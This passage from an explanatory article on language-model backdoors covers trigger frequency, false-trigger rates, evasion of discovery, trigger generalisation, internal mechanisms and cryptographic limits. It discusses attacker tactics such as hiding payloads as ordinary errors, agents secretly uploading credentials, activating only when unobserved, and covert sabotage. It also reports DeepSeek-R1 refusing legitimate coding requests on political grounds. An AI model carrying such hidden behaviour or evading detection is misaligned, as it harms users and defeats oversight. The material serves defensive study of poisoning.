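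Laboratory tests would be more useful if they ran agents through long tasks and reported failures at each stage. They still couldn't show how many people use a poisoned model, how often the trigger appears in their work or what permissions they give their agents. That information has to come from real deployments, and there is none yet for Lazarus. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft has not seen any attacker use the technique.

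## Accidental activation and what it costs the attacker

A backdoor can activate by accident in two ways. Khilar's model, for example, agrees with the user after the phrase "Quartz ledger:". An accountant at a firm called Quartz might happen to put that phrase before a question. The full trigger would then be present, and the model would behave as the attacker trained it to, but on an occasion the attacker didn't intend. The accountant might instead write "Quartz report:" and get the same result, because the model had learned a looser condition than the attacker wanted. That would be a false activation, in which the payload appears without the full trigger.

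The wording of the trigger largely determines how often it turns up by chance, while training largely determines how often false activations occur. Both add to the total:

accidental activations = chance appearances of the trigger × success rate + inputs without the trigger × false trigger rate

### Triggers that turn up by chance

An attacker can count words in real text to estimate how often a trigger will appear by chance. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Model Plants the Trigger* for an unusual attack in which the model, rather than the attacker, writes the trigger. The attacker first asks an innocent question whose natural answer contains the word "dormant", perhaps one about volcanoes. The chat software adds the answer to the conversation history, which the model reads before each later reply. When the attacker then makes a harmful request, the word is already in the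 history, and the poisoned model complies instead of refusing.

In the main tests, the models wrote the word in 22% to 65% of attempts, depending on the model and the amount of poison. With five hand-picked questions, every model wrote it in all 200 attempts. Once the word had appeared, the models complied with 84% to 100% of the harmful requests.

The trigger had to be rare in ordinary conversation but easy to get the model to produce. Zhang and colleagues measured how often candidate words appeared in three collections of English conversations. UltraChat and ChatAlpaca consist mostly of machine-written dialogue, and WildChat contains real exchanges between people and ChatGPT. The table shows the share of conversation rounds that contained each word.

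| Word | UltraChat | ChatAlpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 99.5% | 94.9% | 93.2% |
| python | 0.96% | 1.42% | 3.94% |
| penguin | 0.097% | 0.065% | 0.089% |
| dormant | 0.057% | 0.020% | 0.193% |
| petrichor | 0.008% | 0.000% | 0.004% |

"Petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, would almost never appear by chance, but the researchers judged it too hard to elicit without suspicious phrasing. "Penguin" would have limited the attacker to a few subjects, whereas "dormant" fits questions about volcanoes, bank accounts and biology.

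In a million rounds, "dormant" would appear about 200 times at the ChatAlpaca rate and about 1,900 times at the WildChat rate, almost ten times as often. The WildChat rate is probably the better guide to a public chatbot because it comes from real users. At that rate, up to 3.9% of twenty-round conversations would contain the word. It stays in the conversation history after it appears, but the researchers did not test whether the backdoor still works several turns later.

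Most of these appearances would have no visible effect. The backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, so an accident requires both the trigger word and a harmful request. When a harmless question followed the trigger, the models answered normally in 97% to 100% of cases. If 1% of requests were harmful, whether or not the word had appeared, 1,900 chance appearances would lead to about 19 accidents.

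A payload that replaces every answer has no such protection, so a common trigger would expose it almost at once. *The Invitation Trap* (2026) notes that using words like "I" and "the" as triggers would defeat the purpose of a backdoor. One of its comparison attacks is triggered by "python", which appears in about 3.9% of WildChat rounds. The paper also proposes an attack incidence rate, the likelihood that simulated users set off the backdoor by accident. If the simulated users behave like real ones, this rate is more useful to an attacker than a word count.

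Requiring several words makes a trigger less likely to appear by chance, but the reduction is often smaller than the words' separate frequencies suggest, because related words tend to occur together. If two words each occur in 1% of inputs, independently of each other, both appear in 100 of every million inputs. With two terms from the same field, half the inputs that contain one might also contain the other, and both would then appear in 5,000 of every million.

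### Activation without the full trigger

A backdoor triggered by a long sentence may activate by accident, even though nobody is likely to write that sentence word for word, as Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*. They backdoored a classifier of film reviews using a trigger sentence from Dai and Chen's earlier work, about watching a film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. They then added either the whole sentence or an everyday fragment of it to reviews that should not have received the attacker's chosen label. The table shows how often the classifier gave that label anyway.

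| Text added to the review | Poisoned model | Untampered model |
|---|---|---|
| The full sentence | 96.0% | 6.2% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 94.4% | 6.9% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 92.7% | 6.7% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 39.6% | 5.8% |

Two of the fragments activated the backdoor almost as well as the full trigger, and any reviewer might write them. The poisoned model was 93.4% accurate on ordinary test reviews, practically the same as the untampered model, so the usual measurements did not reveal the problem.

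Yang and colleagues suggest an explanation based on attention scores, which indicate how heavily a model weights each word as it produces its answer. The poisoned classifier's scores were concentrated on the trigger sentence. A fragment of that sentence still received a large share of the attention, which may have been enough to decide the label. The training data contained the trigger sentence only in full or not at all, so nothing in training required the classifier to distinguish a fragment from the whole sentence.

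The false trigger rate measures how often a backdoor activates on text that only resembles its trigger. For a sentence trigger, it is the average success rate of the fragments of that sentence that people might plausibly write. The paper that introduced the measure approximated this with five fragments per trigger. Few reviews in a test set contain any given fragment, so each one was inserted into all the suitable test reviews. A backdoor could therefore score 90% and still activate on very few real inputs, if people seldom wrote the fragments.

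Across five datasets of reviews and online comments, the average false trigger rate of sentence triggers ranged from 55% to 99%. Yang and colleagues then trained models on incomplete triggers paired with correct labels, so that the model had to distinguish part of the trigger from the whole. This cut the rates to between 4% and 10%, while attack success stayed above 95%. The rate on the film reviews was still 8.4%, but most of that was probably ordinary error, since the untampered model mislabelled reviews about 6% of the time.

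The more precise backdoor was sometimes less durable. When the researchers poisoned a classifier on one set of reviews and then fine-tuned it on clean film reviews, the more precise backdoor's success rate fell to 40%, while the ordinary sentence trigger still worked 96% of the time. In two other combinations of datasets, the more precise backdoor's success rate stayed above 94%.

A backdoor can respond to part of its trigger and still rarely activate by accident. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a backdoor in a memory component of a language model. The full trigger worked 96.6% of the time and its first five tokens 79.8%, but the same tokens in reverse order worked only 0.1%. The trigger is made of reserved tokens that ordinary text does not contain, so users would hardly ever supply even part of it.

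In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) applied the idea of a precise trigger to larger models. They split the trigger into two common words, one in the instruction and one in the text it applied to, and intended the backdoor to activate only when both were in the right places. On a dataset of messages labelled by emotion, the attack had a 100% success rate against the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The false trigger rate was at most 2.06% across seven arrangements in which a word was missing or misplaced.

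However, the payload was the label "joy", one of six that the model could normally give. The untampered model wrongly gave that label on 2.2% to 3.0% of the same inputs, so the 2.06% is not evidence of false activation. A payload that an untampered model would never produce is a better test, because every appearance without the trigger must come from the backdoor.

Training on too few poisoned examples made the backdoor much more likely to activate on only part of the trigger. When Huang and colleagues used a third as many poisoned examples, their largest model, with 30 billion parameters, produced the payload on 39% of inputs that contained just one of the two trigger words. The complete trigger worked only 51% of the time, so a backdoor can be unreliable and still activate often by accident.

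The ratio of poisoned to ordinary training examples can also affect how often a backdoor activates by accident. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to send the user's credentials to an attacker when the system prompt gave the year as 2026, and varied the numbers of poisoned and ordinary examples over 161 training runs. When poisoned examples did not outnumber ordinary ones, 31 of the 36 models that acquired the backdoor activated on at most 2% of prompts with an earlier year. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 did. The other models had learned to send the credentials, but not to do so only when the trigger was present.

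Even a carefully trained model's false trigger rate may depend on its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. At the most predictable setting, Pallakonda and colleagues' six main models activated on 0% to 0.6% of untriggered prompts. At the highest temperature tested, they activated on 2% to 4%. A control model trained only on ordinary examples never produced the payload. An attacker who publishes a model can't control the temperature, and people who raise it will see more accidental activations.

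Language models can have precise triggers. Davies and Gal describe experiments with backdoors for switching to German and complying with harmful requests. The models usually behaved normally when given strings that resembled the trigger but didn't match it.

Zhang and Pei tested their data-leaking agents on general questions from a standard collection of instructions. The false trigger rate fell from about 1% with a one-word trigger to 0.1% with four or five words. Their examples of one-word triggers include the names of a streaming program and a dementia drug. General questions would rarely mention either, so most of these activations probably occurred without the trigger.

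A rate of 0.1% means about five activations in 5,000 questions, but the general questions were an easy test. People who download an assistant for livestreamers will mostly ask it about livestreaming, often using one or two words of a longer trigger. Zhang and Pei do not report how often such questions activated the backdoor. Yang and colleagues' results with trigger fragments suggest that the rate could be far higher.

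The attack that uses "dormant" as its trigger shows the same contrast within a single experiment. After an ordinary opening question, the poisoned models still refused 96% to 100% of harmful requests. When the opening question was designed to elicit the trigger but failed, they refused 83% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues do not give refusal rates for the untampered models, so some of the compliance may be normal. But the lower figures suggest that the models sometimes responded to the kind of conversation in which the word usually appears, even without the word itself.

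### Why a small false trigger rate can produce most of the activations

A hypothetical model receives a million queries. The trigger appears in 1 of every 10,000, always where the attacker wants it, and the backdoor then works 96% of the time. The backdoor also activates by accident on 0.2% of all other queries.

- Intended activations: 100 × 0.96 = 96
- Accidental activations: 999,900 × 0.002 ≈ 2,000

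Only about 4.6% of the activations are intended, because the false trigger rate, though much lower than the success rate, applies to 10,000 times as many queries. A medical test for a rare disease can give mostly false alarms for the same reason.

If q is the share of queries with the trigger, a the success rate and f the false trigger rate, then

share of activations that are intended = q·a / (q·a + (1 − q)·f)

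The table applies this formula with a success rate of 96%.

| Trigger appears in | f = 0.2% | f = 0.01% | f = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 query in 100 | 83% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 query in 10,000 | 4.6% | 49% | 91% |
| 1 query in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 1% | 9% |

A rare trigger is unlikely to appear by chance, but the attacker then needs a much lower false trigger rate, which is how often the model activates without the trigger. This rate has to be about as low as the trigger's prevalence for half of the activations to be intended. An attacker who plans to use a secret phrase on one query in a million needs a model that activates without it on only about one query in a million.

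Laboratory tests are usually too small to establish this. If a test of 5,000 ordinary queries produces no false activations, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.06%. In the example, that rate would mean 600 accidental activations and 96 intended ones. An attacker could run many more queries before releasing the model, but would have to guess what its users will ask.

A date trigger is an extreme case because every activation before the date is false. One agent in Pallakonda and colleagues' study activated on 0.3% of requests that gave an earlier year. At that rate, a million such requests would cause about 3,000 uploads before the attack was due to begin.

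### How many useful activations come before discovery

Accidents cost the attacker something because each one gives somebody a chance to notice the backdoor. Suppose that somebody notices each activation with probability d, and that the first one noticed ends the attack. The attacker can then expect about 1/d activations in total. If a share s of them is useful, the expected number of useful activations before discovery is roughly

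s / d

If d is 1%, the backdoor is discovered after about 100 activations on average. In the example, s is 4.6% if every intended activation is useful and no accidental one is, so only about 5 of those 100 activations help the attacker. A more precise backdoor with an s of 90% would give the attacker about 90 useful activations, nearly twenty times as many, even though its payload is equally conspicuous.

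A less precise backdoor is more likely to be discovered before it has been useful even once. The chance is about 17% with s at 4.6% and about 0.1% with s at 90%. It is also discovered sooner, on average, because it activates more often. The backdoor in the example activates about 2,100 times per million queries, so its first 100 activations take about 48,000 queries. If a lower false trigger rate raised s to 90%, they would take about 940,000.

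The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **Each activation has the same, independent chance of being noticed.** Accidents may instead fall on the same people repeatedly, as they might if a backdoor meant for one person's voice also responded to a few similar voices. Someone who sees the same strange output ten times is more likely to report it than ten people who each see it once.
- **One observation is enough.** In practice a user may dismiss a strange answer as a glitch, and the developer may need ten similar reports before investigating. The expected number of useful activations would then be ten times higher in both cases, but the more precise backdoor would keep its advantage.
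- **Discovery ends the attack everywhere.** This is plausible for a model that one company runs centrally, but much less so for a model that thousands of people have downloaded.
- **The model stays in use until discovery.** If its owner retires it sooner, the attacker gets less than s/d.
- **Only intended activations are useful.** A thief who would welcome anybody's credentials benefits from accidental uploads too, so s could be close to 1 even if the false trigger rate were high.

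An attacker might also make the useful activations less noticeable than the accidental ones, for instance by using the backdoor only when nobody is watching. If d is 0.1% for useful activations and 1% for the rest, the expected number of useful activations becomes

s / (0.001·s + 0.01·(1 − s))

This gives about 474 when s is 90%, but still only about 5 when s is 4.6%. When nearly all activations are accidental, the attacker gains almost nothing by being careful with the intended ones.

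### Payloads that look like ordinary mistakes

Accidental activation harms the attacker less if people who see the payload don't find it suspicious. In Khilar's poisoned model, for example, the payload is agreement with a user's wrong suggestion, and the model answers only about 88% of questions correctly without the trigger. Out of a million such questions, it would get about 120,000 wrong, and a false trigger rate of 0.2% would add at most 2,000 errors. Users might notice many of these added errors without having any reason to suspect a backdoor.

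With such a payload, d must be the chance that somebody recognises the backdoor. This may be far smaller than the chance that somebody sees a wrong answer, because recognising the backdoor may require comparing many outputs.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, was asked to complete 50 programming tasks with various irrelevant phrases in the system prompt. The model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without any such phrase, and in 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. A developer who saw one of these vulnerabilities could not have told whether the phrase had caused it. Somebody would need about 400 samples of code with the phrase and 400 without to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference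 statistically.

CrowdStrike sent each model it tested 30,250 prompts, 250 for each of 121 combinations of phrases. With so many combinations, a few would show high rates by chance. The security publication Lawfare suspects that CrowdStrike may have selected particularly bad results, since the 27.2% rate in its report is for one very specific scenario. However, CrowdStrike says that several of the phrases had statistically significant effects, so chance may not explain the whole pattern.

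The company thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have given the model negative associations with certain subjects. If so, the behaviour is not a backdoor, since nobody chose the condition and the output. But a deliberate backdoor with the same effect would be just as hard to notice, and its accidental activations would be hidden among the 19% of answers that were already vulnerable.

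A payload can also escape notice because it occurs where the user doesn't look. Pallakonda and colleagues' agents uploaded credentials alongside the action the user requested, and at the most predictable setting their replies never mentioned the upload. A user who read only the replies would miss both accidental and intended activations, but could catch the first activation by checking the agent's actions, because an upload to an unknown server doesn't look like a mistake in the requested work.

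When accidental activations look like ordinary errors, the attacker can tolerate a much less precise trigger. If each activation has a 0.01% chance of being recognised, a backdoor with s at 4.6% can be expected to activate usefully about 460 times before discovery, instead of 5. By then it will also have activated about 9,500 times by accident, and people the attacker had no interest in will have relied on many of those wrong answers or run the faulty code.

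## How closely the learned condition matches the intended one

Someone who poisons training data can only give the model examples of a rule such as "activate on this phrase and nothing else", and many rules fit the same examples. A model could have fitted Khilar's poisoned examples by responding to the whole phrase "Quartz ledger:", to the word "Quartz", to any two words followed by a colon, or to any unfamiliar opening. Khilar's decoy phrases ruled out some of these alternatives, but an attacker has to think of an alternative to rule it out.

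The learned condition can be wider than the intended one, narrower, or wider in some ways and narrower in others. For example, if every poisoned example has the trigger phrase at the start, the model may respond to half the phrase at the start but not to the whole phrase at the end.

With q, a and f again standing for the trigger's prevalence, the attack success rate and the false trigger rate, the learned and intended conditions disagree on

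q(1 − a) + (1 − q)f

of all inputs. The first term counts triggers that the model misses, and the second counts activations without the trigger. The total is a poor measure of a backdoor with a rare trigger. In the earlier example, where the trigger appeared in 1 query in 10,000, the two conditions agree on about 99.8% of inputs. A clean model that never activates would agree with the intended condition on 99.99%, so the two kinds of error have to be measured separately.

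### Fragments, positions and similar words

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted three backdoors in each of two chat models with 7 billion parameters. Each backdoor made the model answer harmful requests. The triggers were the invented word "BadMagic" and the phrases "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024". The researchers then tested the trigger in different positions in 50 requests, and also replaced it with ten fragments of itself. The table gives the success rates.

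| Model and trigger | Start | Middle | End | Lowest and highest of ten fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, "BadMagic" | 70% | 68% | 56% | 32–66% |
| Llama-2, "Discussing OpenAI" | 66% | 60% | 18% | 36–70% |
| Llama-2, "Current year: 2024" | 66% | 66% | 64% | 30–70% |
| Qwen2.5, "BadMagic" | 50% | 34% | 46% | 6–48% |
| Qwen2.5, "Discussing OpenAI" | 38% | 44% | 18% | 22–44% |
| Qwen2.5, "Current year: 2024" | 58% | 34% | 48% | 20–60% |

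The figures Li and colleagues report vary too much to support their conclusion that a trigger's effect hardly depends on its wording or position. The rate for "Discussing OpenAI" fell from 66% at the start of a request to 18% at the end, which chance cannot easily explain. The gap between 66% and 70% could be chance, because with 50 requests, a measured rate of 66% could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 78%.

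When harmful requests contained only the last three letters of "BadMagic", the Llama model complied with 32% of them. The model may have recognised part of the trigger, or the poisoning may have made it more willing to answer harmful requests in general. The researchers implanted each backdoor with 50 harmful requests that all contained the trigger, so these examples did not train the model to keep refusing when the trigger was absent. Telling the two explanations apart would require the compliance rate without any trigger.

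In a classification experiment reported in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 2 to 3 billion parameters to give the attacker's label to any text containing "James Bond". As a baseline, they used the control phrase "Tom Jerry", which was not a trigger. The models gave text containing it the attacker's label about 20% of the time through ordinary error.

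The researchers also trained models on several trigger phrases at once. In some models, the extra phrases, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", were close to "James Bond" in the model's embedding space, where words used in similar ways have similar numerical codes. In others, the extra phrases were more distant. The table gives the success rates for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Text inserted | Trained on "James Bond" only | With closely similar phrases | With more distant phrases |
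|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| "James" | 42.7% | 70.9% | 43.0% |
| "Bond" | 40.8% | 51.8% | 44.8% |
| Both words, 1 token between | 74.3% | 89.1% | 70.3% |
| Both words, 3 tokens between | 45.1% | 87.2% | 48.7% |
| Both words, 20 tokens between | 43.7% | 86.4% | 45.7% |

With one training phrase, either of its two words alone had some effect, and the words lost nearly all their joint effect once three tokens separated them. Training on several similar phrases made the condition much wider. No exact wording appeared in every poisoned example, so the model presumably learned what the phrases had in common. Less similar phrases widened the condition much less, which suggests that similarity mattered more than the number of phrases.

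The breadth of the learned condition is less certain because the 20% baseline comes from models trained on one phrase or on three unrelated ones. The model trained on similar phrases may have a higher baseline. If it does, almost any name would produce some of the 70.9% seen with "James".

Inputs that a model treats as similar may not seem similar to a person. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes a backdoor in a robot-control model that needed both a particular state and a keyword in the instruction. With the state present, the keyword triggered the backdoor 69% of the time. Natural-language paraphrases, such as "attack now", never did. The bracketed words "[KEY]" and "[STOP]", which the model had never encountered as triggers, worked 48% and 32% of the time. The model had learned the keyword's format rather than its meaning, so a tester who tried only paraphrases would have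 missed the backdoor.

### Scanning 24,000 tokens

The broadest evidence comes from *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which built roughly 800 poisoned models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each kind of triggered instruction, the training data also included the same instructions without the trigger, answered normally. This should have taught the models to behave well whenever the trigger was absent.

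This worked unevenly for backdoors that stop a model refusing harmful requests. The table shows how often models complied with these requests, for the strongest such backdoor at each model size.

| Parameters | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 11% | 38% |
| 4 billion | 13% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 1% | 64% |
| 8 billion | 23% | 82% |
| 12 billion | 45% | 79% |
| 70 billion | 0% | 40% |

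The 7-billion-parameter model learned a fairly clear trigger condition, but the 12-billion-parameter model complied with nearly half of the harmful requests whether or not the trigger was present.

Hughes and colleagues tested whether other tokens also activated the backdoors by attaching about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to around 150 test prompts. They then ranked these tokens and the planted trigger by how often each activated the backdoor. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

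In some models where the planted trigger ranked first, random tokens also often activated the backdoor. In the 8-billion-parameter model with a refusal-removing backdoor, the planted trigger succeeded 97% of the time and the median random token 53%. A 4-billion-parameter model, poisoned to label harmful messages as safe when it read the trigger, gave the wrong label with 97% of the random tokens. In a model of the same size with a refusal-removing backdoor, the planted trigger ranked 345th.

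These models may have learned a condition so loose that almost any token met it, or the training may have weakened their safeguards so much that almost any disturbance was enough. Hughes and colleagues favour the second explanation for most of the unplanted tokens, which they call generic jailbreaks. Their evidence is curvature, which here measures how strongly a token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out a behaviour such as refusal. The planted triggers reduced this reliance sharply, but most of the other successful tokens did not.

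In their earlier post, Hughes and colleagues scanned 12,000 random tokens and a dictionary of possible triggers. A method that combined curvature with a measure of refusal recovered the planted trigger in 42% of cases. Two other methods, which build a prompt step by step by following the model's gradients (the directions in which small changes most affect its output), never recovered it, though they found other strings that made the models comply.

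The 42% figure and the rankings both come from searches whose candidate list included the right answer. Someone investigating a real model could list every token in its vocabulary, but not every phrase. Whether a loose trigger or a weakened safeguard produced a harmful answer matters to whoever repairs the model, since the two faults may need different remedies, but it makes no difference to the person who receives the answer.

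### Triggers that the training data never showed

A backdoor can respond to a trigger that never appeared in the training data. In one *ToxScreen* backdoor, the poisoned prompts referred to Joe Biden in various ways, such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", but never as "Joe Biden", which the researchers then used as the trigger. In the 8- and 12-billion-parameter models, refusal-removing backdoors with single-token triggers or indirect triggers like this one reached success rates of 72% to 82%.

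A backdoor whose trigger the model must infer is sometimes called inductive. The trigger "Joe Biden" is a mild case, because both words appeared in the poisoned prompts, but not together. More surprisingly, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also worked in the 8-billion-parameter model, with success rates of up to 97%. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model had generalised from one man to prominent US political figures.

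The 97% figure is hard to interpret alone, because random tokens also often worked in a model of that size. But the politicians' names also cut the curvature measure to 14–22% of its normal value, as a planted trigger does, so they probably acted through the backdoor. It would be useful to test the names of athletes or actors too. If those worked as well, the learned category would be famous people, and the backdoor would activate far more often in ordinary use.

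This kind of spread can help an attacker, and Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor relied on it. But for an attacker who wanted to affect only questions about Biden, it would also activate the backdoor on questions about his predecessors, creating more chances of discovery.

An experiment's scoring method can also hide the spread. Another *ToxScreen* backdoor was meant to make models speak negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up. It succeeded in 55% to 100% of cases, compared with at most 3% on prompts about other subjects. However, the scoring counted only negative remarks about Musk in answers that discussed him. A model that also spoke negatively about every other chief executive would have received the same low score on prompts about other subjects. The training data included neutral answers about other subjects, which should have limited the spread, but this measure cannot confirm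 that it did.

### Triggers that reuse what the model already has

Gu and colleagues pictured a backdoor as a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the main one. At least one kind of backdoor in language models is less separate from the rest of the model than that. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined three models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. Three Latin words in sequence switch the model's output from English to French or German.

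The researchers looked for the responsible attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. They ran the model with the real trigger and with a fake Latin phrase of the same length. They then replaced one head's output in the fake-trigger run with its average output from real-trigger runs, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. A large increase meant the head carried information about the trigger. They used a similar method, comparing English text with text in other languages, to find the heads that normally represent the output language.

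For each case they listed the ten most important heads, then measured the overlap between two lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap between trigger heads and language heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance. The trigger therefore shared three to six of its top ten heads with ordinary language processing.

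Information about the trigger formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model's layers. Later components then handled it partly as they would handle a passage of real French or German. In such a backdoor, the model only has to learn to recognise the trigger and connect it to an ability it already has. This may help explain why small amounts of poisoned data can be enough for simple payloads. It also means that several different inputs can lead to the same output through the same components.

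At least four of the ten trigger heads were not on the corresponding language list, so the overlap is only partial. Disabling the shared heads also disrupted German but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers attribute the French result to the large amount of French training data, which may make French a default for these models.

Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work in the same way. The evidence from refusal-removing backdoors is mixed. Li and colleagues found that a trigger in the Llama model made the internal representation of a harmful request resemble that of a harmless one, which suggests that the model then answered it in the usual way. But Hughes and colleagues found that the internal direction associated with a behaviour such as refusal was often a poor guide to the backdoor that altered it.

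If many inputs can reach the same internal state, removing one trigger may leave others working. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested this on image classifiers in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They measured the average shift that a trigger caused in a classifier's internal representation, then altered clean images until the images produced a similar shift and the attacker's label.

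In another experiment, the classifiers were repaired first. On a ten-category image dataset, one repair method cut the original trigger's success rate to between 8% and 21%, where chance would give 10%. New patterns computed for the repaired classifiers still succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. After a second repair method, the original trigger succeeded 7% to 10% of the time and the new patterns 63% to 85%.

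These results may overstate how much of the backdoor remained. Small computed changes to an image can often make even an unpoisoned classifier choose a particular label. The procedure rewarded changes that followed the trigger's internal direction, but the natural control is to run it on an unpoisoned classifier.

Only part of this applies to language models. One trigger's failure does not prove the backdoor is gone in a language model either. Shared attention heads are one reason, because deleting the heads that produce French would also damage the model's ordinary French. The computed patterns are less relevant. Abad and colleagues had full access to the classifier and made a separate pattern for each image by adjusting pixels in tiny steps. Text has no equivalent of a slightly altered pixel, and no ordinary user would produce such a pattern by accident.

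### Exact triggers in theory

A trigger with no near misses is possible in principle. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed how to build one from a digital signature scheme. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The backdoored classifier changes its answer if its input carries a valid signature.

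The attacker can make a small change to any input so that it passes the check. Someone who can only query the backdoored model has no feasible way to find even one input on which its output differs from the original model's. An almost correct signature fails the check, so fragments and similar strings don't trigger the backdoor. Inputs also practically never pass by accident. If passing required 128 particular bits, for example, about one random input in 3 × 10^38 would pass.

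Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, put exactness into the definition of a backdoor. Their definition takes the form of a game:

1. The attacker chooses a normal function f and a distribution D of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on x*, but disagrees with f on inputs drawn from D with probability at most ε.
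4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could hide the backdoor too easily. The definition therefore requires a method of inserting backdoors that works for a typical trigger.

A small ε means a precise backdoor, which helps a defender with unlimited computing power. If f* almost always agrees with f, the defender can learn f's behaviour from the outputs of f*, predict the normal output for the suspicious input and compare it with the actual one. This works with near certainty when ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the available functions can fit. A defender with realistic limits on computing power can fail. Christiano and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions,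 no efficient method defends the class of all reasonably sized circuits.

Poisoned language models are often much less precise than this definition requires. A model that activates on 0.2% of ordinary inputs has an ε of at least 0.2%, however rare its trigger is. Poisoning can also change answers unrelated to the payload, as Hughes and colleagues found with TruthfulQA.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker cannot install a signature-based trigger by poisoning data if the condition reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If the training succeeded, the finished model would activate on triggered inputs and stay inactive on others, so the training procedure would have learned the condition from labelled examples. Anyone else with as many labelled examples could then run the same procedure and obtain an equally accurate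 copy of the condition. But a signature is useful because nobody without a key can learn to recognise or forge it this way, so poisoning cannot teach a condition with that kind of secrecy.

Kaneko tested the claim on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two conditions that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success rate and a defender's ability to reconstruct the condition rose together when the key was a single position in the input. Both stayed at chance when reconstructing the condition required solving a hard cryptographic problem.

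This result does not apply to the cryptographic constructions, because their attackers have powers that a data poisoner lacks. In Goldwasser and colleagues' work, the attacker controls the finished model or, in one version, the random numbers used in training. In Christiano and colleagues' work, the attacker chooses the backdoored function directly. A data poisoner supplies examples and has to accept whatever function training produces. Kaneko's proof does not cover attackers who write a condition directly into the weights, or who design the training inputs around a secret so that they differ from the inputs on which the backdoor will operate.

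The proof also does not make real triggers easy to find, because it assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which the owner of a poisoned model seldom has. Learned triggers can still be precise. A rare string is easy to learn, and some of the backdoors in earlier experiments almost never activated without their string. But poisoning cannot guarantee precision, whereas ordinary program code can, as in Fogel and colleagues' altered chat templates.

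### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

Some conditional behaviour has no known author. For example, CrowdStrike found that the phrase about Tibet raised DeepSeek-R1's rate of vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2%. The phrase is a weak trigger, because roughly 70% of the vulnerable programs written with it in the prompt would have been vulnerable anyway. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

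The effect on refusals was much stronger. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without an outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself. The model sometimes wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning, then refused in one line.

In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. Every version had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. The flaws were milder when the request was for a football fan club's site. The Uyghur prompt combined several sensitive terms, so the test cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

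A deliberate backdoor is one possible explanation, but CrowdStrike doubts it. A saboteur would probably aim for an increase of more than 8 vulnerable programs per 100.

CrowdStrike prefers the explanation that political training had an unintended effect. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". If DeepSeek trained the model to comply, it may have intended the trigger to be political questions, but the model may have learned to react to any mention of a political subject, even in a request for code. This explanation fits the refusals particularly well. It may also fit CrowdStrike's finding that a smaller model, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, often showed stronger biases than R1. The smaller model may have learned the pattern from those answers without anyone intending it.

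Two more ordinary explanations deserve testing. Any charged or distracting detail might make a model write worse code, even if it had nothing to do with Chinese politics. CrowdStrike's list of phrases included "run by the Islamic State", and if that phrase had as large an effect as Tibet, Chinese politics would be a poor explanation. The scoring could also be wrong, because a language model judged the code. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 samples that a person had also rated. Random mistakes would tend to hide a difference between the phrases, but if the model rated code that mentioned Tibet more harshly, it could have created one.

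If the political-training explanation is right, DeepSeek's engineers could have listed every topic they had trained the model to treat cautiously and still not predicted that one of those topics would affect the security of a payment page.

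## Hidden behaviour without a fixed trigger

An attacker might give the model an aim and let it decide when to act, rather than choose a fixed trigger such as a phrase or a date. Such a model could complete thousands of tasks properly and then sabotage the one that mattered to the person it secretly served.

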